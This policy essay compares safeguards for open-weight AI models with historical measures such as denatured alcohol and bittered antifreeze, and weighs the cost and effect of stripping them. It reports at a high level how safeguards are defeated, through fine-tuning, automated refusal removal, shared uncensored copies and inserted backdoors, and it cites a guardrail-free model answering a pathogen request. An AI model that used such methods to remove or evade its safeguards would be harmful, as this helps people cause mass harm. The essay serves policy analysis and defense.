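A count of 140 favored words is more than five standard deviations above average and would occur by chance in roughly one in 100 million texts. If someone rewrote half of the text, the count would probably fall to about 120. A count that high occurs by chance in about one in 350 texts, so a university that used 120 as its threshold would wrongly flag nearly 30 of every 10,000 honest essays. A watermark can therefore provide strong evidence about a long, unedited text but not about a short or heavily revised one.

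Users can leave this kind of watermark out of an open-weight model's output, because their own software chooses each word from the probabilities the model calculates. A developer can train the model to produce the pattern by itself, but further training may weaken the pattern. The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry a mark that machines can detect. This may work for companies that want to obey the law, but a criminal running a private copy has no reason to leave the mark in place.

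A fingerprint identifies a model rather than its output. The developer might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then put that question to any model it suspects is a copy. An investigator who has both sets of weights can also compare them directly, since light fine-tuning usually changes most of them only slightly. Either method can reveal that a company has renamed somebody else's model, but heavier retraining makes the evidence less clear.

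Fingerprints in the weights don't carry over when someone trains a new model on an older model's answers, a process called distillation, because the new model has its own weights. This limits their use in the most prominent recent dispute about copying, in which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using distillation to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports strong suspicions of distillation on an industrial scale but no evidence that K3 had learned from Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. Logs of unusual account activity may be better evidence in such cases than anything inside the finished model.

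Provenance records document where a file came from. A developer can publish a digital signature for its weights, and anyone who downloads them can check that the file is identical to the original. The check fails if even one weight has changed. A hospital can use it to avoid installing a secretly altered model, but it doesn't show what has changed or whether the change is harmful. AI-generated images can also carry provenance records, but a copy may lack the record, so a missing record proves little about where the image came from.

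None of these methods identifies the person using a private model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a campaign letter in favor of open weights, accepts that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

More than 200 companies and other organizations signed that letter, which urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions. It was part of an argument set off by the release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish weights.

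The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve safety, because many outside researchers can examine an open model and find weaknesses, and because defenders need abilities comparable to those of attackers. The nonprofit EleutherAI, which led the Deep Ignorance research on data filtering, also signed, so a group can support open weights and still want to alter them.

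Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign. In a post setting out the company's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little to stop terrorists or hackers, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate US businesses.

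Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not it publishes them. Amodei's second worry is that people will use AI for biological or cyber attacks, a risk Amodei thinks may be higher with open models. Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Startup and university models below the capability threshold would be exempt.

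The sharpest disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This objection is persuasive for biology but less clearly right for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw, although many organizations are slow to install repairs. Testing models by subject would account for this difference, which a single rule for all open weights would ignore.

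Anthropic's critics suspect a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that burden open ones could benefit it. But an exemption for less capable models answers part of the objection. Mishcon de Reya considers this exemption the right structure but warns that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the others build products on those models.

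MacCarthy also opposes banning all open models, but would go further than testing and ban individual models that fail. Critics usually object that only law-abiding companies would comply, because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. A ban would therefore make dangerous models harder to find, but do little about private copies or foreign hosts. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that effective controls would need China's cooperation.

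### Responsibility for downstream changes

Suppose someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and shares the result, and a third person uses it in an attack. The attacker is the most clearly responsible. The White House order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. The original developer's obligations are much less clear, because somebody else made the dangerous change.

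Legislators have placed most duties on a model's original developer and few on people who alter it. The California and New York laws define a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations for training. That apparently excludes a person who spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning. European Commission guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. In the protein-model experiments, restoring the missing knowledge took about 0.4 percent of the original computation, well below that threshold.

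New York's law also expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. It doesn't let victims sue for violations, although other laws may. Mishcon de Reya writes that no court has yet decided whether it is negligent to release an open-weight model that later enables a large attack.

Developers can fairly argue that they can't supervise strangers' computers. If they were liable for every later change, few would publish weights, and users such as Mishcon de Reya's investigators would lose a tool they need. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a term that usually means legal protection for people who meet set conditions.

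The argument is weaker when the change was easy to predict. MacCarthy notes that people can remove some models' safeguards in minutes, and describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model whose guardrails had been removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer would have worked, so the test shows only that the model would answer. Before release, a developer can investigate whether a model without safeguards would be able to help with such a request, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

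Developers could reasonably be responsible for testing how dangerous a modified version of their model might become and for reporting the results honestly. A person who deliberately removes safeguards and distributes the model should answer for doing so, and hosting sites could have a duty to take down copies they know to be dangerous. Developers' legal protection would then depend on what they did before release, while they still controlled the weights.

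## Where the physical cases and AI models match and differ

Rules for alcohol, gas and antifreeze could inform rules for open-weight models, but only where the models resemble those products in relevant ways. Researchers seldom compare the models and products directly, so most of the comparisons below are inferences from the separate cases, not published findings.

| | Harm to reduce | How people chose the method | Who enforces it | Who pays | How it fails | Evidence |
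|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured alcohol | Lost tax on drink, and later drinking during Prohibition | Government chemists tested mixtures and matched them to trades | Tax officials, through permits and inspections | Manufacturers, more through paperwork than additives | Criminals remove or mask the additives, batch by batch | Little known fraud among permit holders; no good count of injuries prevented or caused |
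| Gas odorants | Explosions from unnoticed leaks | Bureau of Mines tests of which smells made people complain | Gas companies test, and state inspectors check their records | Gas customers, and factories that sulfur harms | Odorant fades, or people don't notice it | Customers find real leaks by smell; no count of explosions prevented |
| Bittering agents | Poisoning of children and pets | Makers borrowed an alcohol denaturant, and researchers ran taste tests | States, then a voluntary industry agreement | Buyers, at under 3 cents a gallon | Some people and animals swallow the product anyway | Children dislike the taste, but poison-center records show no clear benefit |
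| Crush-resistant OxyContin | Injecting and snorting | The manufacturer developed it and the FDA approved it | The FDA | Patients and insurers, through the lack of generics | People swallow tablets whole or switch to heroin | Less misuse of OxyContin, but no demonstrated fall in overdoses |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Help with biological, chemical and computer attacks | Researchers compare methods on benchmarks | Each developer decides | Users who work on neighboring subjects | Fine-tuning, often for a few hundred steps | Good test scores until someone retrains the model |
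| Data filtering and removable modules | The same attacks | Keyword searches, classifiers and labels pick out hazardous text | Each developer decides | Users who work on the missing subject | Fine-tuning for under $100 in small models, or hazardous text in the prompt | Filtering survives harmless retraining; no evidence on real attacks |

### Hidden, missing or sold in grades

Unlearning with a method such as RMU resembles adding a denaturant because it probably leaves most of the knowledge in the model's weights, just as denaturing leaves the alcohol in the barrel. A bootlegger who removed the denaturant from industrial alcohol didn't have to make the alcohol, and someone who retrains an unlearned model likewise doesn't have to teach it biology from the beginning. Alcohol is easier to check for, because a laboratory can measure it directly in a bottle of screen wash, while a developer has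 to attack a model to find out what knowledge is left in it.

Filtering the training data is more like never making the alcohol. A factory that receives no alcohol has none to divert, but people can still distill their own, as many bootleggers did by the end of the 1920s. Leaving something out of a product therefore protects people only if the ingredients are hard to get. Most of the data needed to train a model of viral proteins is in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data they filtered out.

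The comparison isn't exact, because a filtered model still contains related knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its predictions about viral proteins improved. The improvement closed 63 percent of the gap with the original unfiltered model, without any of the excluded data. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

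Missing knowledge isn't always slow to restore, either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues mathematically that excluding every hazardous document doesn't determine how quickly a model could learn the subject later. The researchers also took the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, whose training had included the hazardous documents, and rearranged some of its internal numbers without changing its answers. In their attack, this model then recovered more slowly than a filtered one. The result covers only particular attacks with a limited budget, but it means that slow recovery alone doesn't prove knowledge is missing.

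Removable modules resemble the two tiers of denatured alcohol and might support something like the many specially denatured formulas. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 in a small test on children's stories, the model still performed much worse on deleted topics than on the ones it kept.

Holders of permits for specially denatured alcohol seem to divert very little of it, which is encouraging for this kind of tiered access. But a dishonest permit holder can divert only the alcohol it has bought, whereas a single leak of a model's complete weights could give everyone the fuller version.

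### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Most toddlers stopped drinking orange juice after a few sips when it contained a bittering agent, but researchers found no clear reduction in poisonings when antifreeze was made bitter. Similarly, a model's low score on the WMDP benchmark, which tests for hazardous knowledge, may not mean fewer attacks, because people may be held back by something other than not knowing the answers to its questions.

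Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an ability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible route to harm. A tester should therefore ask what is stopping a particular person and whether the model would help them overcome it. The obstacle may be money, equipment or laboratory practice, none of which multiple-choice questions measure. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet relates protein models' scores to biological risk.

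Researchers could check taste tests of bittering agents against thousands of poison-center records. They have nothing comparable for AI-assisted attacks, and for the worst kinds they may never have enough cases to count. If one of these attacks would happen once in ten years on average, and a safeguard halved that rate, the chance of no attack in five years would be about 61 percent without the safeguard and 78 percent with it. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

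More common harms are easier to study. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators who track such images could, in principle, see whether building safeguards into a model led to fewer of them. They would also have to check whether offenders had moved to another model. This kind of check was missing from most of Purdue's studies of OxyContin.

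### One barrel and one file

The largest difference between alcohol and AI models is the cost of copying. Once someone has removed a model's safeguards, copying the altered model costs almost nothing. If renaturing alcohol costs $10 a gallon, treating 1,000 gallons costs $10,000. A larger operation may be cheaper per gallon, but the cost never falls as low as that of copying a model.

With an open-weight model, one person can restore the missing ability and publish the result. If the restoration costs *C* and *N* people share the copy, each person's share is:

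*C* ÷ *N*

Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost for their largest protein model at no more than about $80. If 1,000 people share the copy:

$80 ÷ 1,000 = $0.08

Sharing could matter even more for large models, which few people could afford to restore alone. If restoring one cost $1.2 million, 1,000 people splitting the cost would pay $1,200 each, and a million would pay $1.20 each. Sharing can also cancel the gains from a better safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi's method made recovery about 20 times as expensive as filtering alone did, but if 20 people split the cost of one restored copy, each would pay about what one person would pay to undo filtering alone.

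Research on piracy supports part of this comparison. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written for Microsoft by Biddle, England and colleagues, examines the illegal sharing of music, films and software. It notes that small-scale copying of physical goods had usually cost too much to be worthwhile, while police and courts could stop large operations. Digital files weakened both limits. With some copy protection, a person who defeated it on one device could also help everyone else do the same, which the paper calls "break once, break everywhere". Bootleggers could share a recipe for renaturing alcohol too, but each still had to treat his own barrels.

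People already remove the refusals from AI models and share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 of these modified models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, excluding repackaged copies. Each was repackaged an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on an ordinary computer. After a tool automated the removal process in late 2025, the number of modified models published rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

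*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit of more than 8,600 altered models with tens of millions of downloads. If the total was 20 million, the average was:

20,000,000 ÷ 8,600 ≈ 2,300 downloads per model

A value of 1,000 for *N* is therefore realistic for a popular model, although some people download the same file repeatedly and a few models probably account for most of the total. Both sources describe models that no longer refuse requests, but neither shows that anyone has published a large model with restored knowledge of weapons.

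### Costs that copying does not divide

A share of 8 cents is not the full cost of misusing a model. For each person, the total is closer to:

*C* ÷ *N* + own costs + (chance of being caught × penalty)

People who download a fine-tuned model benefit from the data and skill that went into it without needing either themselves. But someone must first have the data and skill, and be willing to publish the result. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is a meaningful obstacle. Unwillingness to publish may be a larger one. Many hobbyists will publish a model that answers rude questions, but far fewer would want to be known for one that helps people make pathogens.

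A user also needs skills and equipment that a file can't provide. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe an experiment in which a drug-discovery program proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within a few hours on a 2015 laptop. An attacker, however, would still have had to make one of the chemicals and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen customers' requests.

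These other costs determine how much copying matters. Suppose an attack requires $50,000 of equipment and materials. Restoring a model for $80 adds 0.16 percent to the bill, so an attacker saves very little by using a copy someone else has restored. But the safeguard also adds very little protection here, even if every attacker has to undo it separately. Producing a fraudulent message or an abusive image requires hardly anything besides the model, so *C* ÷ *N* may be most of the cost, and free copies make a large difference.

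Users also have to trust whoever supplied the model. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which makes it easier for someone to insert a backdoor, a harmful behavior that stays hidden until something triggers it. Someone may also have restored the model badly. A user who knows little biology can't easily tell whether its answers about a virus are right, much as a bootlegger's customer couldn't taste wood alcohol. This may become less of a problem as more people try the same copy and report on it.

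The risk of being caught could instead rise as a file becomes popular, because popular files attract attention. Biddle and colleagues considered legal action the most powerful challenge to file sharing. Lawyers had closed the early central music servers and effectively shut down Napster, the first big sharing service. Even on networks without a central server, a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files, so investigators had few targets to pursue.

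Altered AI models have a similar weak point. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies, and one of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Removing a few such accounts might reduce *N* more than pursuing the thousand or so people who alter the models. Removing them would probably do more to stop casual users than a terrorist, who needs only one copy. Biddle and colleagues also expected people to keep sharing privately among friends, where outsiders could hardly observe them.

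### Recalls, new formulas and rival models

A customs officer can test a suspicious bottle of alcohol, seize the rest of the batch and trace its seller. The government can also change the formula, and the new mixture replaces the old as people use it up. Even antifreeze without a bittering agent, which sits in garages for years, eventually runs out. A model's published weights don't run out, and the developer can't recall them or improve the safeguard in copies that people already have.

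Meanwhile, the cost of undoing that safeguard falls. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Epoch AI's estimates that computing gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year, or 4.2 times if better algorithms are included. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of about 2.7 or 74, so an $80 attack would cost about $30 or $1. To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, a developer would need a safeguard that costs about $27,000 or $740,000 to undo today. The faster rate may be too pessimistic, because it describes training from scratch, and fine-tuning may not improve as quickly.

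The post also points out that nobody would pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equivalent model. The same limit applied to industrial alcohol. Once bootleggers could make their own alcohol cheaply, a denaturant that was harder to remove would have given them another reason to distill instead.

People can also put the missing knowledge in a filtered model's prompt, which has no real equivalent in the physical cases. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that knows a subject would be better at finding the right papers, as human experts are, but they knew of no direct test on large models. If they are right, filtering would still hinder someone who doesn't know what to look for.

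The possible harm from AI models is also much larger. A gallon of badly renatured alcohol can blind or kill the people who drink it, whereas one misused model might help somebody start a pandemic. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year, on average, than keeping them closed with good safeguards. Tainted alcohol of every kind killed perhaps 1,000 Americans a year during Prohibition.

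The estimate is one writer's judgment, and it depends mostly on a small chance of a very large disaster. For example, a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people gives the same average. The post argues that open weights could reduce even larger risks from later AI systems by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a government could justify placing much heavier burdens on legitimate users than it does to prevent tax fraud.

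Finally, unaltered products from other suppliers remain available. OxyContin is a close match for AI here, because Purdue altered its own tablet while other companies kept selling ordinary opioids. In Europe, a weak denaturing formula approved in one country similarly led to alcohol fraud in others. If one developer filters virology out of its training data and a rival releases an equally capable model trained with it, the first developer's filter provides very little protection.

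Heroin was deadlier than the OxyContin tablets it replaced, but someone who switches from one AI model to another of equal ability is usually no more dangerous than before. Switching makes a safeguard less useful, but it increases harm only if the second model is more capable or harder to supervise, for example when the person moves from a hosted service to a private copy.

### Whom an imperfect safeguard stops

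Researchers have long accepted that a safeguard in open weights may do no more than make misuse expensive. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training models so that adapting them to a harmful task would take more work. Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people who can cause serious harm is worthwhile even if some still get through. They weigh the harm an intervention prevents against the legitimate use it destroys. In simplified form, a safeguard is worth having if:

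harm from misuse × share prevented > value of legitimate use × share lost

Suppose a filter prevents 10 percent of the harm from misuse and reduces the model's value to legitimate users by 0.1 percent. The filter is worthwhile if misuse does more than a hundredth as much harm as legitimate use does good. An imperfect safeguard can easily meet this condition if it barely affects legitimate users.

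The case for building safety into AI models is clearest for accidents, where a safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning still protects users even if an attacker could remove it in an afternoon. But the antifreeze evidence suggests that accidents may do too little harm for a safeguard to make a visible difference.

Some evidence also suggests that convenience matters to casual users. 10a Labs counted new applications on the programming site GitHub that used models without refusals. The number rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began accelerating in mid-2025, as a popular program made such models easier to install and months before automation multiplied the supply. This timing fits the idea that many people use whatever is easy to set up, though it doesn't prove the cause. Only a quarter of these applications were explicitly malicious,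 so this is not mainly evidence about attackers.

Stopping most people can reduce even the risk of a catastrophe. Imagine that 1,000 people would use a model to attempt a mass attack, each with a 1 percent chance of success. At least one would almost certainly succeed. If a safeguard stopped 990 of them, the chance that any attack succeeded would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

The safeguard does not lower the risk, however, if it stops only people who would have failed anyway. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are skilled, with a 10 percent chance of success each, and the others have no chance. If all ten can undo the safeguard, the risk that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent with or without it (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

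The argument for imperfect safeguards is therefore right if unskilled people with a model's help would cause a substantial share of the harm, and if most of them would give up rather than find a restored copy or another model. Car immobilizers worked under similar conditions, because opportunistic thieves had no easy way to buy a professional's skill.

### False confidence

Critics reply that the most dangerous people will get past the safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* observes that someone who can pay to produce and weaponize a pathogen may not be deterred by spending another $10,000 to remove a safeguard. It adds that AI agents are getting better at the engineering this removal requires, so a lack of skill may soon stop fewer people. The argument is strong for well-funded groups and weaker for individuals who have access to a laboratory but little money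 or experience with AI. There is no good estimate of how many such individuals exist.

Another objection is that defenses should be mainly outside the model. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful, so it will help some attackers and refuse some innocent users. This is a good criticism of refusals but a weaker one of filtering, which doesn't require the model to judge anyone's intentions.

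These arguments show at most that a safeguard is useless, but it becomes harmful if it makes other people careless. The evidence from the physical cases is mixed. Many prescribers overestimated the safety of abuse-deterrent opioids, but nobody measured whether bitter antifreeze made pet owners less careful.

For AI models, the most worrying form of carelessness would be a decision to publish a more dangerous model because it has a safeguard. Suppose that the safeguard prevents 20 percent of the harm but persuades the developer to release a model that would otherwise do twice as much:

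0.8 × 2 = 1.6

The expected harm is 60 percent higher than if the developer had released the weaker model with no safeguard. In this example, the safeguard's benefit disappears once the more capable model is 25 percent more dangerous than the weaker one (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Governments could make the same mistake if they accepted a filter in place of other precautions, such as screening orders for dangerous chemicals.

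Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that only improve their results. But a developer that tests the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, has less reason for false confidence, because it has assumed the safeguards will fail. The critics would be right that weak safeguards do harm if companies' records showed that the safeguards had led them to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed, but not if the companies would have made the same release decisions without them.
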